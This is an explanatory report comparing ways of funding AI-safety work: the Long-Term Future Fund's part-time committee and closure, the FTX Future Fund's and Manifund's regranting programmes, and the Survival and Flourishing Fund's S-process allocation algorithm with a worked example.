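Part-time committees are hard to staff because the people best suited to them are those whose time is most valuable elsewhere. Bergal had trouble hiring managers, especially for technical alignment, and admitted that she was not very persuasive because she doubted that people doing good work in the field should take on the extra job. Other managers disagreed, but four permanent managers besides the previous chair left while she was there, generally to concentrate on their other work.

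### Slow replies and missing reports

Managers usually worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. Five of them would provide 15 to 50 hours between them. In the year to March 2023 the fund received 878 applications, about 17 a week, which leaves between one and three hours for each, including references, scoring and correspondence. (Guest managers added some capacity, but the chair's own time went partly on assigning work and chasing deadlines.)

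In the payout report *April 2023*, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a median response time of 29 days for the previous 16 months. Bergal put the mean over the fund's whole history at 54 days. The periods differ, but a mean that far above the median suggests that some applicants waited a very long time. She had replaced three application rounds a year with rolling applications, which brought in projects that could not wait for a deadline. But volunteers could no longer do the work in one busy stretch and then go back to their jobs. They had no manager in the ordinary sense, so nobody could count on them to work regular hours.

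Public reporting suffered first. Bergal stopped requiring detailed write-ups because the managers were overwhelmed, and hoped they would continue voluntarily, but they mostly did not. Grantees could also ask to be left out of the public reports. When the fund made its first anonymous grant in 2020, it asked an outside researcher, Rohin Shah, to review the decision. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked to be left out. Bergal defended both changes as a way to make more good grants, even though the public would learn less about grantmaking. This tradeoff is reasonable for donors who already trust the managers, but it gives new donors little evidence for judging the fund.

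A former manager who commented on Bergal's account was more critical, writing that managers had little time and support but a fair amount of power, and that the money moved mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. The commenter wanted full-time managers from a wider pool, even if they had less expertise.

### From $9 million a year to $1.2 million

Manifund puts the fund's giving at $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but the fund's own figures show a higher peak. The table combines the fund's figures with Manifund's count for 2025 and figures from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024).

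| Period | Applications | Grants | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 141 | $5.4M |
| 2025 | no figure | 20 | $1.2M |

The 2025 row may be a little low, because EA Funds adds grants to its public database late.

The first part of the fall was due to a lack of money. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, more people applied and donors gave less. In August 2023 EA Funds said that the Long-Term Future Fund could spend $1 million a month on good projects but expected only $120,000 a month in donations. Open Philanthropy had agreed to add two dollars for every dollar donated over six months, up to $3.5 million, which raised the expected total to $360,000 a month. With that matching, the fund needed another $213,000 a month from the public to close the remaining $640,000 gap.

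Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the fund's money, and the matching offer was part of a deliberate separation of the two funders. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while she chaired the fund, and her supervisor sat on the board of the fund's host charity. Parikh said some fund managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than he thought necessary. So before 2023, small projects that applied to both funders got a less independent second opinion than the separate names suggested. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Open Philanthropy had stopped paying for the grants by April 2025 but still covered operating costs.

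The large drop in 2025 is more likely to have happened because nobody was running the fund full-time than because it was short of money. When the fund closed, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given away in the previous year. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (February 2026) described the fund as being in "maintenance mode" until it could hire a full-time chair. In spring 2025 all four EA Funds had only two full-time employees between them. EA Funds also stopped legal checks and payments for new grants in June and July 2025 while it prepared to move to a new legal entity (EA Funds, 2025). But managers could still evaluate applications, and a two-month delay can explain only a small part of the drop.

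The Animal Welfare Fund had the same host as the Long-Term Future Fund and went through the same pause, but it had a full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, and raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Animal charities draw on different donors, so full-time leadership may not fully explain this growth. Still, the growth suggests that the host was not to blame for all of the Long-Term Future Fund's problems.

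### What the host charity would allow

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers never had final authority over grants. In April 2019 the fund labelled its grants as recommendations, pending checks by the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre separated from EA Funds in 2020 and took it back in July 2025. Throughout, both were projects of two charities, one British and one American, now called Effective Ventures.

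The host charity has to answer for every payment. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) states that the charity makes grants only where they have a clear link to its charitable objects. It also lists bad publicity from an inquiry by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, among the main risks. In November 2023 the trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity, so the fund spent its last years under a host that was winding down.

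Most of the fund's grants raised no problem, but Parikh wrote that many of those he was most excited about did. Some raised legal difficulties because they involved individuals, companies or policy work, and some could embarrass the Centre and effective altruism generally. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time. He found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". Outsiders cannot easily see such a limit, because a manager who expects trouble may never put the grant to a vote. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable, but he did not want to work under it and believed the other managers felt the same.

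### Why the managers closed it

Parikh gave several other reasons when he announced the closure in August 2026. Few funders made AI-safety grants when the fund began, but by 2026 several had large programmes for career changes, technical research and policy. The managers also had better uses for their time. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

His most interesting reason was that he did not think a shortage of evaluator hours was the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He cared more about whether people in AI safety could notice important ideas that others underrated and act on them. Muehlhauser argued for more grantmakers, but he also wanted most new staff to do something other than assess applications, so the two disagree mainly about whether a full-time grantmaker is well placed to see what the field is missing. Whether or not evaluator hours are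 the main limit on spending billions well, they were plainly an obstacle for the Long-Term Future Fund itself, as its applicants knew.

Parikh did not want to give the name to a new team, because he thought the track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds for donors, took the same view. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that its assessment of the old fund does not apply to the successor, which it plans to evaluate in early 2027. This is honest, but it shows a weakness of relying on a handful of volunteers, because donors have to start again when those volunteers leave.

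The part-time committee would probably have lost control of the fund in any case. The Centre had said in February that it expected to relaunch the fund with a new name and scope. In April, EA Funds' new director, Loïc Watine, was hiring full-time leadership for it. He wrote that strategy, donor relations and the search for grantees needed someone's full attention, and admitted that some applicants had waited too long.

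### The remaining money and the Transformative AI Fund

The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the balance, roughly $2.8 million. They planned to give it to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The other $0.9 million or so went to start the Transformative AI Fund. When EA Funds rejoined the Centre in 2025, the Centre promised that donations to one fund would not be reallocated to another. The seed grant fits poorly with that promise, although the two funds cover much of the same ground and the managers treated the transfer as an ordinary grant.

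Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time. It focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and drops the old fund's work on pandemics and nuclear weapons except where AI is involved. Grants will typically be under $150,000, with none above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. The fund can still support the individuals and companies that caused legal difficulties before, and the Centre says it is improving its procedures for them.

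Lundin's fund keeps open applications. Its launch announcement argues that funders who decide what should exist and then look for a founder will miss projects that nobody thought to ask for, and that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot happens. The fund expects most grants to achieve little and a few to do well enough to justify the rest. Coefficient's active grantmaking takes a different approach, but both are meant to produce organisations that can use the coming money.

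The new fund has promised quarterly reports and faster, more reliable decisions. At the start of November it quoted a response time of six to eight weeks, longer than the old committee's median in 2022 and early 2023, and warned applicants that replies were taking longer than usual. The public database did not yet list any of its grants, but it also had no third-quarter grants from any of the EA Funds. The new fund's first report is due before the end of 2026. Some of the old managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a spin-off. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a scoring rule almost identical to the one the managers used before.

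## Giving individuals their own budgets: the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager who liked a project could fund it only if its average score cleared a threshold. A regrantor can decide alone, as long as whoever holds the money finds nothing illegal or harmful in the grant. Two programmes have given regrantors budgets for AI safety and related causes. The FTX Future Fund ran the much larger one, but it lasted less than nine months. Manifund has run a small one since 2023 and wants to expand it.

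### The Future Fund's experiment

The Future Fund was part of the foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and paid for work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had been the first manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. In February 2022 the Future Fund announced a regranting trial with 21 people. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, large funders don't always know about the best opportunities, so the fund wanted regrantors with good ideas that its own staff were likely to miss.

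The fund invited some regrantors from its own networks and let other people apply or recommend someone. It favoured people who did not have easy access to money, and warned that many of the effective altruists it most admired would get no budget. It chose participants partly at random, which helped prevent quarrels over who got in. By April it had more than 100 regrantors.

Budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, with more near the low end, and expired after about six months. The fund set aside more than $100 million in total. At least 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form.

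A regrantor found the project, dealt with the recipient and sent the fund a recommendation. Staff expected to approve it by default. They checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest, bad effects on the community and breaches of charity law, and usually answered within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that effective-altruist donors already supported.

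Regrantors earned more if they made more and better grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the Future Fund itself later supported the projects they had started. This is a sensible way to reward finding good projects early, but it also gave regrantors a reason to choose projects the staff would like, even though the programme was meant to make up for the staff's blind spots.

*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) compared regranting with the fund's two other ways of finding grants. The averages below are calculated from its totals.

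| Who found the grant | Grants by mid-2022 | Amount | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | $185,000 |
| Applicants to an open call | 69 | $26M | $377,000 |
| Fund staff | 25 | $73M | $2.9M |

Few regrants were close to the average size. The 110 regrants of less than $50,000 totalled about $2 million, and many paid for students or people changing careers. Eleven regrants of $500,000 or more accounted for $23 million, including $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant. AI projects received $11 million of the $31 million. When Manifund launched its own programme, it wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regrants, probably confusing the amount set aside with the amount granted.

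The staff liked regranting best of the three methods. Most of the regrants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have known about, and regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. This comparison leaves out the time spent by the more than 100 regrantors, which could easily have exceeded what the staff saved.

Beckstead and colleagues also estimated that the fund would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantor's opinion any special weight. So for most of the money, regrantors helped by finding projects that the staff would have approved anyway, and a good scout with no budget could have done much of that. The case for also letting regrantors make the decisions depends on the other 20%, roughly $6 million, and the fund did not say which grants those were.

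More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. The fund planned to review the quality of the grants systematically after the trial ended in October. The review never established whether the grants were good, because FTX collapsed in November.

### What the collapse did to grantees

The Future Fund's staff resigned in the week that FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune (2022) quoted their open letter, which warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A later Fortune (2022) article reported that the fund had awarded $160 million across all its programmes by 1 September. Financial Advisor's *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* cited a person familiar with the matter, who said that some $90 million in promised grants would never reach the recipients.

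Some grantees who had already been paid also risked having to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover gifts it made beforehand, because the money may belong to its creditors. The American Bankruptcy Institute, summarising a Reuters report, described university researchers who had lost promised funds and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to.

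The bankruptcy lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations from the whole FTX group. They pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest were not worth the cost of recovering. According to an excerpt in *FTX Examiner Report*, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. *EV updates* reports that the two Effective Ventures charities, which hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, repaid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Someone with a $20,000 regrant was therefore much less likely than a large charity to receive a demand, but could still have left a job for a salary that was never paid.

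Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited applications from stranded grantees without promising them funding. It eventually gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, and supported some organisations separately. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* also warned that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants, since more projects would be competing for its money. The collapse therefore hurt some applicants who had never dealt with FTX.

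The collapse of FTX shows that having more than 100 independent decision-makers offers no protection when they all depend on one donor. It doesn't show that regranting was a bad way to choose projects, because the staff's own $73 million of grants came from the same source and carried the same risks. A careful committee spending FTX's money would also have left unpaid promises and repayment claims. However it chooses projects, a programme can reduce these risks by raising money from several donors and holding the cash before anyone promises it.

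Regranting may have made the damage worse in one respect, because the Future Fund encouraged regrantors to find individuals and get them started quickly, and individuals cope less well than institutions when a grant fails to arrive. Regrantors also lend their reputations to a donor they may know little about. MITRE, a research organisation, and the website Our World in Data had both walked away from Future Fund grants months earlier because of red flags they declined to describe. A student offered a grant by a trusted mentor would have been less likely to look for warning signs.

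### How Manifund makes a regrant

Manifund began as the charitable arm of Manifold, a prediction-market company that had received a $1 million investment through a Future Fund regrantor. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor, known as D, who liked the Future Fund's design and wanted to spend $1.5 million on something similar. Manifund opened its programme that summer.

A donor gives money to Manifund, a registered US charity, and either names the regrantors or lets Manifund choose them. In 2023, the donor D chose the regrantors with the largest budgets, up to about $400,000 each, and Manifund chose a second group with about $50,000 each. Manifund deliberately gave some of the smaller budgets to people with little record of making grants. For the 2025 round, it looked for regrantors with good taste in people and projects, at least five hours a month to spare, and knowledge of places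 or subjects that the big funders covered poorly. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who already had other ways to direct money.

Applicants post their plans and budgets on Manifund's website, where anyone can read and comment on them. A regrantor can choose from these proposals or ask somebody to post one. The regrantor then offers an amount and is supposed to explain the choice in public. Several regrantors, and ordinary donors, can fund the same project.

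Manifund checks that the project is legitimate, legal and consistent with its charitable purpose. It reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, but promises strong deference to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, with extra scrutiny. After approval, the money goes to the recipient's Manifund account for withdrawal. Manifund says a grant can go from recommendation to bank account in less than a week. Regrantors who find good projects can receive more money from Manifund or from donors who like their work.

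The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names secret, while Manifund publishes theirs along with every grant. Commenters on the Future Fund's update defended secrecy, arguing that a public list would attract a flood of requests and help applicants tailor projects to the most persuadable regrantor. Publicity also has a drawback for applicants, since rejected proposals stay online. But publicity lets other funders see who backed a project and why, and lets donors check a regrantor's record before giving them more. Manifund sends applicants with sensitive projects elsewhere.

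Manifund does not pay its regrantors. Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, commented at the launch that regranting was hard work and that he would like regrantors to be paid as the sums grew. Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, replied that he suspected the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad from outside. Gooen also wanted a full-time investigator to gather information for all the regrantors. This would have made the programme better informed but brought back some of the central staff that regranting is meant to do without.

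### Where Manifund's regrantors have given

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports that 22 regrantors have made 331 grants since 2023, giving $5.1 million to 201 projects. The average grant is about $15,000. Regranting is a fairly small part of what Manifund does, since the $6 million it moved in 2025 also includes direct donations and other funders' grants.

The first round went unevenly. According to Manifund's review of 2023, the five regrantors with the largest budgets were well known, had good judgement and were very busy. They initiated only five grants themselves, and $400,000 was not enough to persuade most of them to spend much time looking. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, made nine grants and got a bigger budget. Much of the group's money still went unspent until the last weeks of the year, when Hubinger and two of the others suddenly recommended more than Manifund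 could pay for, and it had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved. A regranting programme that already has its money can therefore still disappoint grantees if nobody tracks what the regrantors have offered.

The 11 regrantors with small budgets began 11 grants and supported 41. Manifund rated this group 8 out of 10 and the famous group 7. It responded in 2025 by inviting more regrantors and giving each of them less money.

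Manifund says 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in its 2025 round, which ran until June 2026. Its data page lists 146 grants, about three-quarters of them for $10,000 or less. The entries add up to about $450,000 from Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, $350,000 from Joel Becker of the evaluation group METR, and $215,000 from Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS training programme. Together, these three gave just over half of the round's money. Three of the first ten regrantors Manifund announced made no grants.

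The Future Fund's trial had the same pattern: halfway through, most regrantors had done nothing and a few had asked for more. This isn't necessarily a fault. If Manifund can tell which regrantors are active and good, it can move money to them and let the others lapse. But donors can't assume that all 13 regrantors are searching equally hard, each in a different part of the field.

### Do regrantors know about projects that other funders miss?

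Manifund's case for regranting starts with local knowledge. A mentor who has worked with a young researcher for six months knows things about that person that a stranger couldn't learn from an application. Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, calls this the sweet spot: a donor may know from public information that Hubinger is an expert, but only Hubinger knows which of the people he has mentored is ready to start something.

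Becker tried to check whether he had such an advantage. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he looked back at eight grants worth about $51,000 that he made in the second half of 2023. He had expected his large professional network to supply the ideas, but only one grant came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one came from something he would have known anyway. He guessed that he had met too few people in person that year, and that nobody tells someone with a fraction of $50,000 to spend about a great person who should start a great organisation.

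This is only one regrantor's experience, and he judged himself more harshly than his record warranted. Three of his eight grantees would not have asked anyone for money without his prompting. A regrantor can evidently find new projects without secret information, just by talking to people and asking what they need.

Becker also worried about the other regrantors, because more than 30% of Manifund's funding at that point had gone to MATS, Apollo Research and the Long-Term Future Fund, which other funders knew well. One commenter blamed the Long-Term Future Fund's share on Open Philanthropy's matching offer, which had made donations to that fund look unusually attractive, though this may explain only one of the three. Richardson's review of regrants that were a poor fit for the programme also found large sums going to established groups.

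The 2025 round is harder to judge. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum. Together these two received a quarter of the money. Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, so it may have received the money sooner than it otherwise would have. Lightcone was already well known, but the regrantor Lauren Mangla argued that it had trouble raising money from the usual funders. Manifund's guidance allows such grants because a large funder may know about a good project but be unable to support it for reputational reasons.

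But regrantors aren't using local knowledge when they fill a gap that everyone can see. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had wanted to spend his budget on individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. In December he gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of what he had left, and said this was not the kind of grant he had planned.

The local-knowledge premise is false if regrantors all know the same people, or if they mostly fund projects that the big foundations have already seen and would support. Funders could test the second possibility by asking Coefficient, before each regrant, whether it had heard of the recipient. The Future Fund's staff did something like this when they judged that most regrants were new to them, but their team had existed for only a few months.

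### How much speed does a regrantor add?

One person can decide faster than a committee. The Future Fund's clearest example involved Braden Leach, a law student who had written a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention. A regrantor liked the paper and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, so Leach could still turn down a law firm's offer, whereas a three-month review would have come too late.

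Regrantors' speed advantage over other funders is smaller than it was. BlueDot and Coefficient now make some decisions within days or a couple of weeks, using their own staff. Funders can evidently be fast without regrantors if fewer people have to approve each grant.

Manifund's one-week figure is also measured from the regrantor's recommendation, so it leaves out the wait for a busy regrantor to notice the proposal, which in 2023 could apparently last until December. Grantees care about the whole delay. Someone close to a regrantor may get an answer the same day, but a stranger who posts a proposal may never get one.

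The speed argument fails if regrantors are slow to look at projects, or if the projects would do about as well with the money two months later. It is strongest for a student with a job offer, a conference next week or an experiment that has run out of computing credits. It is much weaker for an established organisation planning next year's budget, and Manifund makes this point in its guidance to regrantors.

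### One person's judgement

Manifund also argues that people make better speculative grants when they are directly responsible for the result. The Long-Term Future Fund proposal mentioned earlier, which three managers scored 4, 3 and 1, would have failed in August 2023. It would have gone ahead if the manager who scored it 4 had held a personal budget.

Whether this is an improvement depends on who was right. In a field where a few grants produce most of the benefit, strong support from one well-informed person may be a better sign than mild approval from three. But the low score might also have come from the only manager who understood why the plan would fail. Gooen, who had seen both systems, preferred the committee's averaging and thought he made better grants in a team. Chen replied that teams take time to coordinate, and that he would rather move fast on grants under about $20,000.

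Becker's experience supports the claim about responsibility. He had previously given to charity with little thought. As a regrantor, he felt that projects would happen or not happen because of him, a responsibility that committee members can more easily avoid by blaming the vote. He also did not want to look foolish in front of his peers, and he thought this social pressure mattered more than the larger sums. Because of it, he planned to stop his regular donations and give less often, with more thought.

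Yet the same problem can return when regrantors share a website. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" over the research groups Timaeus and Apollo, in which every regrantor thought they were obviously good but nobody wanted to pay. Another participant complained that people gave $1,000 or $2,000 to signal support and hoped others would supply the rest. If each regrantor expects someone else to fund a project, nobody is responsible for it. The premise also fails if people's separate judgements are mostly noise, because an average would then be more accurate than any one of them. Giving every enthusiast a budget also makes it easier to make a harmful grant, which raises the separate question of who can stop it.

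### The first $100,000 and the last

Manifund's most interesting argument, from its 2026 appeal, is that "many people's first $100k of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100k". This can be true even if regrantors are no better than professionals, because even an excellent grantmaker uses up the best ideas first, and a beginner may have one idea that is better than the professional's hundredth.

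Suppose a professional has already made a hundred grants of $100,000, and the next few would each do 5 units of good. Ten regrantors have worse judgement and fewer ideas than the professional. Each would do 9 units of good with a first $100,000, 5 with a second and 3 with a third. A donor has another $1 million to give.

| Where the next $1 million goes | Calculation | Good done |
| --- | --- | --- |
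| To the professional | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| To ten regrantors, as their first $100,000 | 10 × 9 | 90 |
| To ten regrantors, as their second $100,000 | 10 × 5 | 50 |
| To ten regrantors, as their third $100,000 | 10 × 3 | 30 |

The donor should give the first $1 million to the regrantors and could give the second to either. By the third, the professional is the better choice. The professional's hundred earlier grants may have averaged 15 units each, but that doesn't matter because the donor can't fund those grants again. This is a good argument for giving some money to regrantors, but it also implies a limit on how much each one should get.

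The result could easily be the opposite. If the professional's next grants would still do 10 units each, the donor should give everything to the professional. There is some evidence that they would, since Coefficient's technical team judged that the quality of its own grants had stayed about the same as the team expanded. But if a foundation has too few staff to spend its money, the next dollar given to it may produce nothing for a year, which strengthens the case for regrantors.

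Regrantors' ideas may also overlap. If five of the ten choose the same project and it needs only $100,000, four of them must move to their second choices, and the total falls from 90 to (6 × 9) + (4 × 5) = 74. Regrantors who all live in Berkeley and socialise together are therefore worth less to a donor than the same number of people who don't know each other. This is the strongest reason for Manifund's interest in people from other countries and fields.

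A regrantor may also run out of good ideas well before spending $100,000. Becker thought his own returns fell sharply after about $10,000. He knew from the first day that he wanted to give $7,200 to the AI-consciousness researcher Robert Long, and considered it by far his best grant. After that, he wrote, a bet on him was a bet on his taste rather than his private knowledge. If other regrantors are similar, each one's first $100,000 goes to one excellent small grant and many ordinary ones.

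Manifund disagreed, and thought most people with $50,000 pots could use $200,000 to $500,000 a year. Becker partly agreed. He could name more than $200,000 of larger grants he would have made with a bigger budget, and said he would be comfortable allocating about $1 million part-time. These positions are compatible if the later grants were worth making but much less exceptional than the first. The later grants would still have to beat what a professional could do with the money, and neither Becker nor Manifund measured whether they would.

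Regrantors also spend a lot of time on small sums. Becker's best estimate was that he spent 59 hours on his $51,000, not counting the extra time he spent for fun, which is about $860 an hour. Muehlhauser's $30 million for a new Coefficient grantmaker, over a 2,000-hour year, comes to $15,000 an hour. The comparison is unfair to Becker, who had only a small budget to give away. Still, regranting can look cheap partly because the regrantors' time does not appear in anyone's budget.

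### The Falcon Fund

In April 2026, Manifund went further with the idea of trusting one person. Abramovitch and Austin (2026), in *Manifund's Falcon Fund*, announced a fund in which many donors can pool their money and Marcus Abramovitch, a former trader and one of Manifund's most active regrantors, decides alone where it goes. The fund supports animal welfare, especially efforts to make sure advanced AI turns out well for animals, such as tests of how AI models treat animals' interests and a watchdog for the use of AI in factory farming.

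The Falcon Fund makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide in less than a week. Abramovitch planned to approach promising people himself and take no salary, while Manifund charges 5% to handle the legal work and payments. They hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May. A donor gets the simplicity of a pooled fund without a committee, but has to trust one person with the whole donation, whereas in ordinary regranting the donor can split it between several people.

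The comments on the launch showed how much that trust depends on shared values, because people can agree that a regrantor spots successful founders early and still disagree about whether they want those founders to succeed. The announcement cited Abramovitch's early investment in Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work, as evidence that he could spot talent. Michael Dickens objected that this did not belong in an AI-safety record, because the company denied that misaligned AI was a serious danger. Abramovitch said he would have left it out, but Chen had insisted on including it and thought the company was good or at least neutral for the world.

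### The 2026 proposal

For its next AI-safety round, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million. That would pay for a programme like the last one, with 10 to 15 regrantors starting at $100,000 each and more money for those who made exciting grants. Its more ambitious plan needs $5 million:

- 15 regrantors with good records would start with $200,000 each, or $3 million.
- 20 others would start with $50,000 each, or $1 million.

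These pots add up to $4 million. The proposal does not assign the other $1 million, but top-ups are the obvious use for it. Manifund asks donors to add 5% for its own costs.

This design addresses some of what went wrong in 2023. It gives larger sums to people who have already shown they will use them, and spends only a fifth of the money on finding out who else is good. If half of the 20 newcomers did nothing, $500,000 would sit idle for a while, which would be worth tolerating to find another Becker or Kidd. Manifund would need to take back unused budgets, though, probably well before December to avoid another rush.

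Manifund later published a list of 34 people it would like to recruit, not all of whom had agreed. It suggested $50,000 for each if the programme raises $2 million. That would cost $1.7 million and spread the same minimum budget over more than twice as many people as the original plan. The diminishing-returns argument favours this version, at least if all 34 will make the effort, but the previous rounds suggest that many would not.

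The list includes former regrantors, investors, founders Manifund funded early, and people who work on policy, which earlier rounds had supported less often. It also includes a few professional grantmakers. Manifund had mostly avoided them in 2025, but now argued that they come across projects too small or too strange for their employers to fund. This is plausible. Longview, for example, rarely considers grants under $200,000, so its staff may hear about a good $20,000 project and have no way to pay for it.

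Manifund's claim that regranting is easy to expand depends on the same hope. Hiring a grantmaker requires managers and training, as Coefficient has found, whereas a regrantor with a small budget can start at once and get more money if the first grants look good. But Manifund must still judge whether those grants were good, and that takes time whether or not the grantmaker is an employee.

### AI-company employees who pay for their own pots

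Some of Manifund's best regrantors have worked at AI companies. They knew the research and the researchers, but their wealth was mostly in shares they could not sell, so other donors supplied their budgets. By 2026 many of these regrantors were rich, or soon would be, and it seemed odd to ask people who earned much less to give them $100,000 to donate. So Manifund asked them to fund part of their own budgets, while it handled the contracts and payments.

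Manifund first tried this with Leo Gao, an AI researcher who wanted help with very small grants. *Find funding fast* reports that he launched his programme the same day he sent Manifund the plan, asking for ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. He soon made ten grants of $10,000, mostly for technical AI safety. In August 2026, Manifund opened the arrangement to anyone with at least $50,000 to give away that year.

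A self-funded regrantor isn't strictly regranting, since the money is their own and they could give it away without Manifund's help. But much of this wealth will probably end up in donor-advised funds, most of which pay only established charities. An independent researcher who needs six months' salary would have to find a charity willing to receive the grant and pass it on. Manifund can act as that charity by checking the grant, getting the agreement signed and sending the money.

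Manifund can also lend to and invest in companies, which most donor-advised funds will not do. Jueyan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, used Manifund to invest $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. If a loan is repaid or an investment makes money, the proceeds normally return to the regrantor's account for further grants.

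When regrantors fund themselves, Manifund doesn't need to raise money for people who already have it, and they may be more careful with their own. Regrantors usually get their influence from a budget, which they receive because a donor or Manifund thinks they have good judgement, and which grows if they use it well. A self-funded regrantor can continue after ten bad grants. Publishing the reasons for each grant would at least let others see the mistakes, but nobody could cut the budget in response.

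The restrictions on Anthropic stock may also keep many of the company's employees out of the programme in its first year. Those who join will often know the best projects because they work beside the people running them, and some of those projects will involve judging or criticising their employers. That conflict exists whoever supplies the money, but an outside donor who funds a budget can at least give it to someone else.

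## The S-process: combining several evaluators' judgements by algorithm

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, while Manifund lets each regrantor decide alone. Since 2019 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has tried to get some of the advantages of both. Its evaluators read and debate the same applications but don't have to agree. Each one estimates how much good additional money would do at each project, and an algorithm uses these estimates to calculate who should fund what.

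The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* credits the method to five people, including Tallinn, Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The S stands for "simulation", because the software shows participants where the money would go before anyone commits it. For each round, the funders agree on four to twelve evaluators, called Recommenders. The funders can still reject the resulting recommendations. Most of the money has come from Tallinn.

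### The algorithm

An evaluator draws a marginal value function for each project. The curve gives the good that one more dollar would do once the project has received a certain amount. In 2021 evaluators set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The default was a straight line:

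v(x) = a × (1 − x/L)

Here a is the value of the first dollar, x is how much money the project already has, and L is the most it could use. If L is $1 million, the dollar after the first $500,000 does half as much good as the very first dollar. Funders draw the same kind of curve for each evaluator to show how much they value the next dollar that evaluator directs.

The program then hands out the money in steps of $1,000:

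1. It looks at the curves of the funder whose turn it is and finds the evaluator with the highest remaining value.
2. It looks at that evaluator's curves and finds the project with the highest remaining value.
3. It assigns $1,000 of the funder's money to that project and moves along the curves to the next dollar.
4. It goes on to the next funder, and continues until the money runs out.

In notation, let W(f, e, y) be the value funder f puts on the next dollar directed by evaluator e, who has already directed y of that funder's dollars. Let V(e, p, x) be the value evaluator e puts on the next dollar for project p, which already has x dollars from everyone together. At each of funder f's turns:

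- e = the evaluator with the largest W(f, e, y)
- p = the project with the largest V(e, p, x)
- y for that funder and evaluator, and x for that project, both rise by $1,000

Because x counts everyone's money, an evaluator stops allocating money to a project once others have given it enough. Evaluators also draw a curve for "hold", an imaginary project that returns money to the funder for a later round. A real project gets money only while funding it is worth more than holding the money. In the second round of 2021, any one evaluator given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, but together they found enough projects to spend nearly all of it.

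The program compares an evaluator's numbers only with the same evaluator's other numbers. Doubling every value leaves the grants unchanged, so evaluators gain nothing by exaggerating all their numbers equally, and nobody has to decide whether one person's 8 means the same as another's.

The evaluators' curves can't start low and then rise. This is a limitation because a project that needs $200,000 to hire its first two people may achieve nothing with $50,000, and an evaluator who believes this can only draw a curve that approximates their view.

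### A worked example

Suppose Maria has $10 million to give and Tom has $5 million. They look at a project called Alder. Maria thinks it should get up to $100,000 and Tom would go up to $150,000. When both want to pay for the same dollars, they split the bill in proportion to their budgets, which is the rule Lightcone Commons uses. (In the step-by-step version, Maria takes two turns for each of Tom's, which comes to the same thing.)

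| Part of the grant | Maria pays | Tom pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $100,000 | 10/15 × $100,000 = $66,667 | 5/15 × $100,000 = $33,333 |
| Last $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

Tom is the smaller donor but pays more, because he wants more of the project. If they had given separately without talking, Alder might have received $250,000, more than either thought it could use. If each had waited for the other to give, it would have received nothing.

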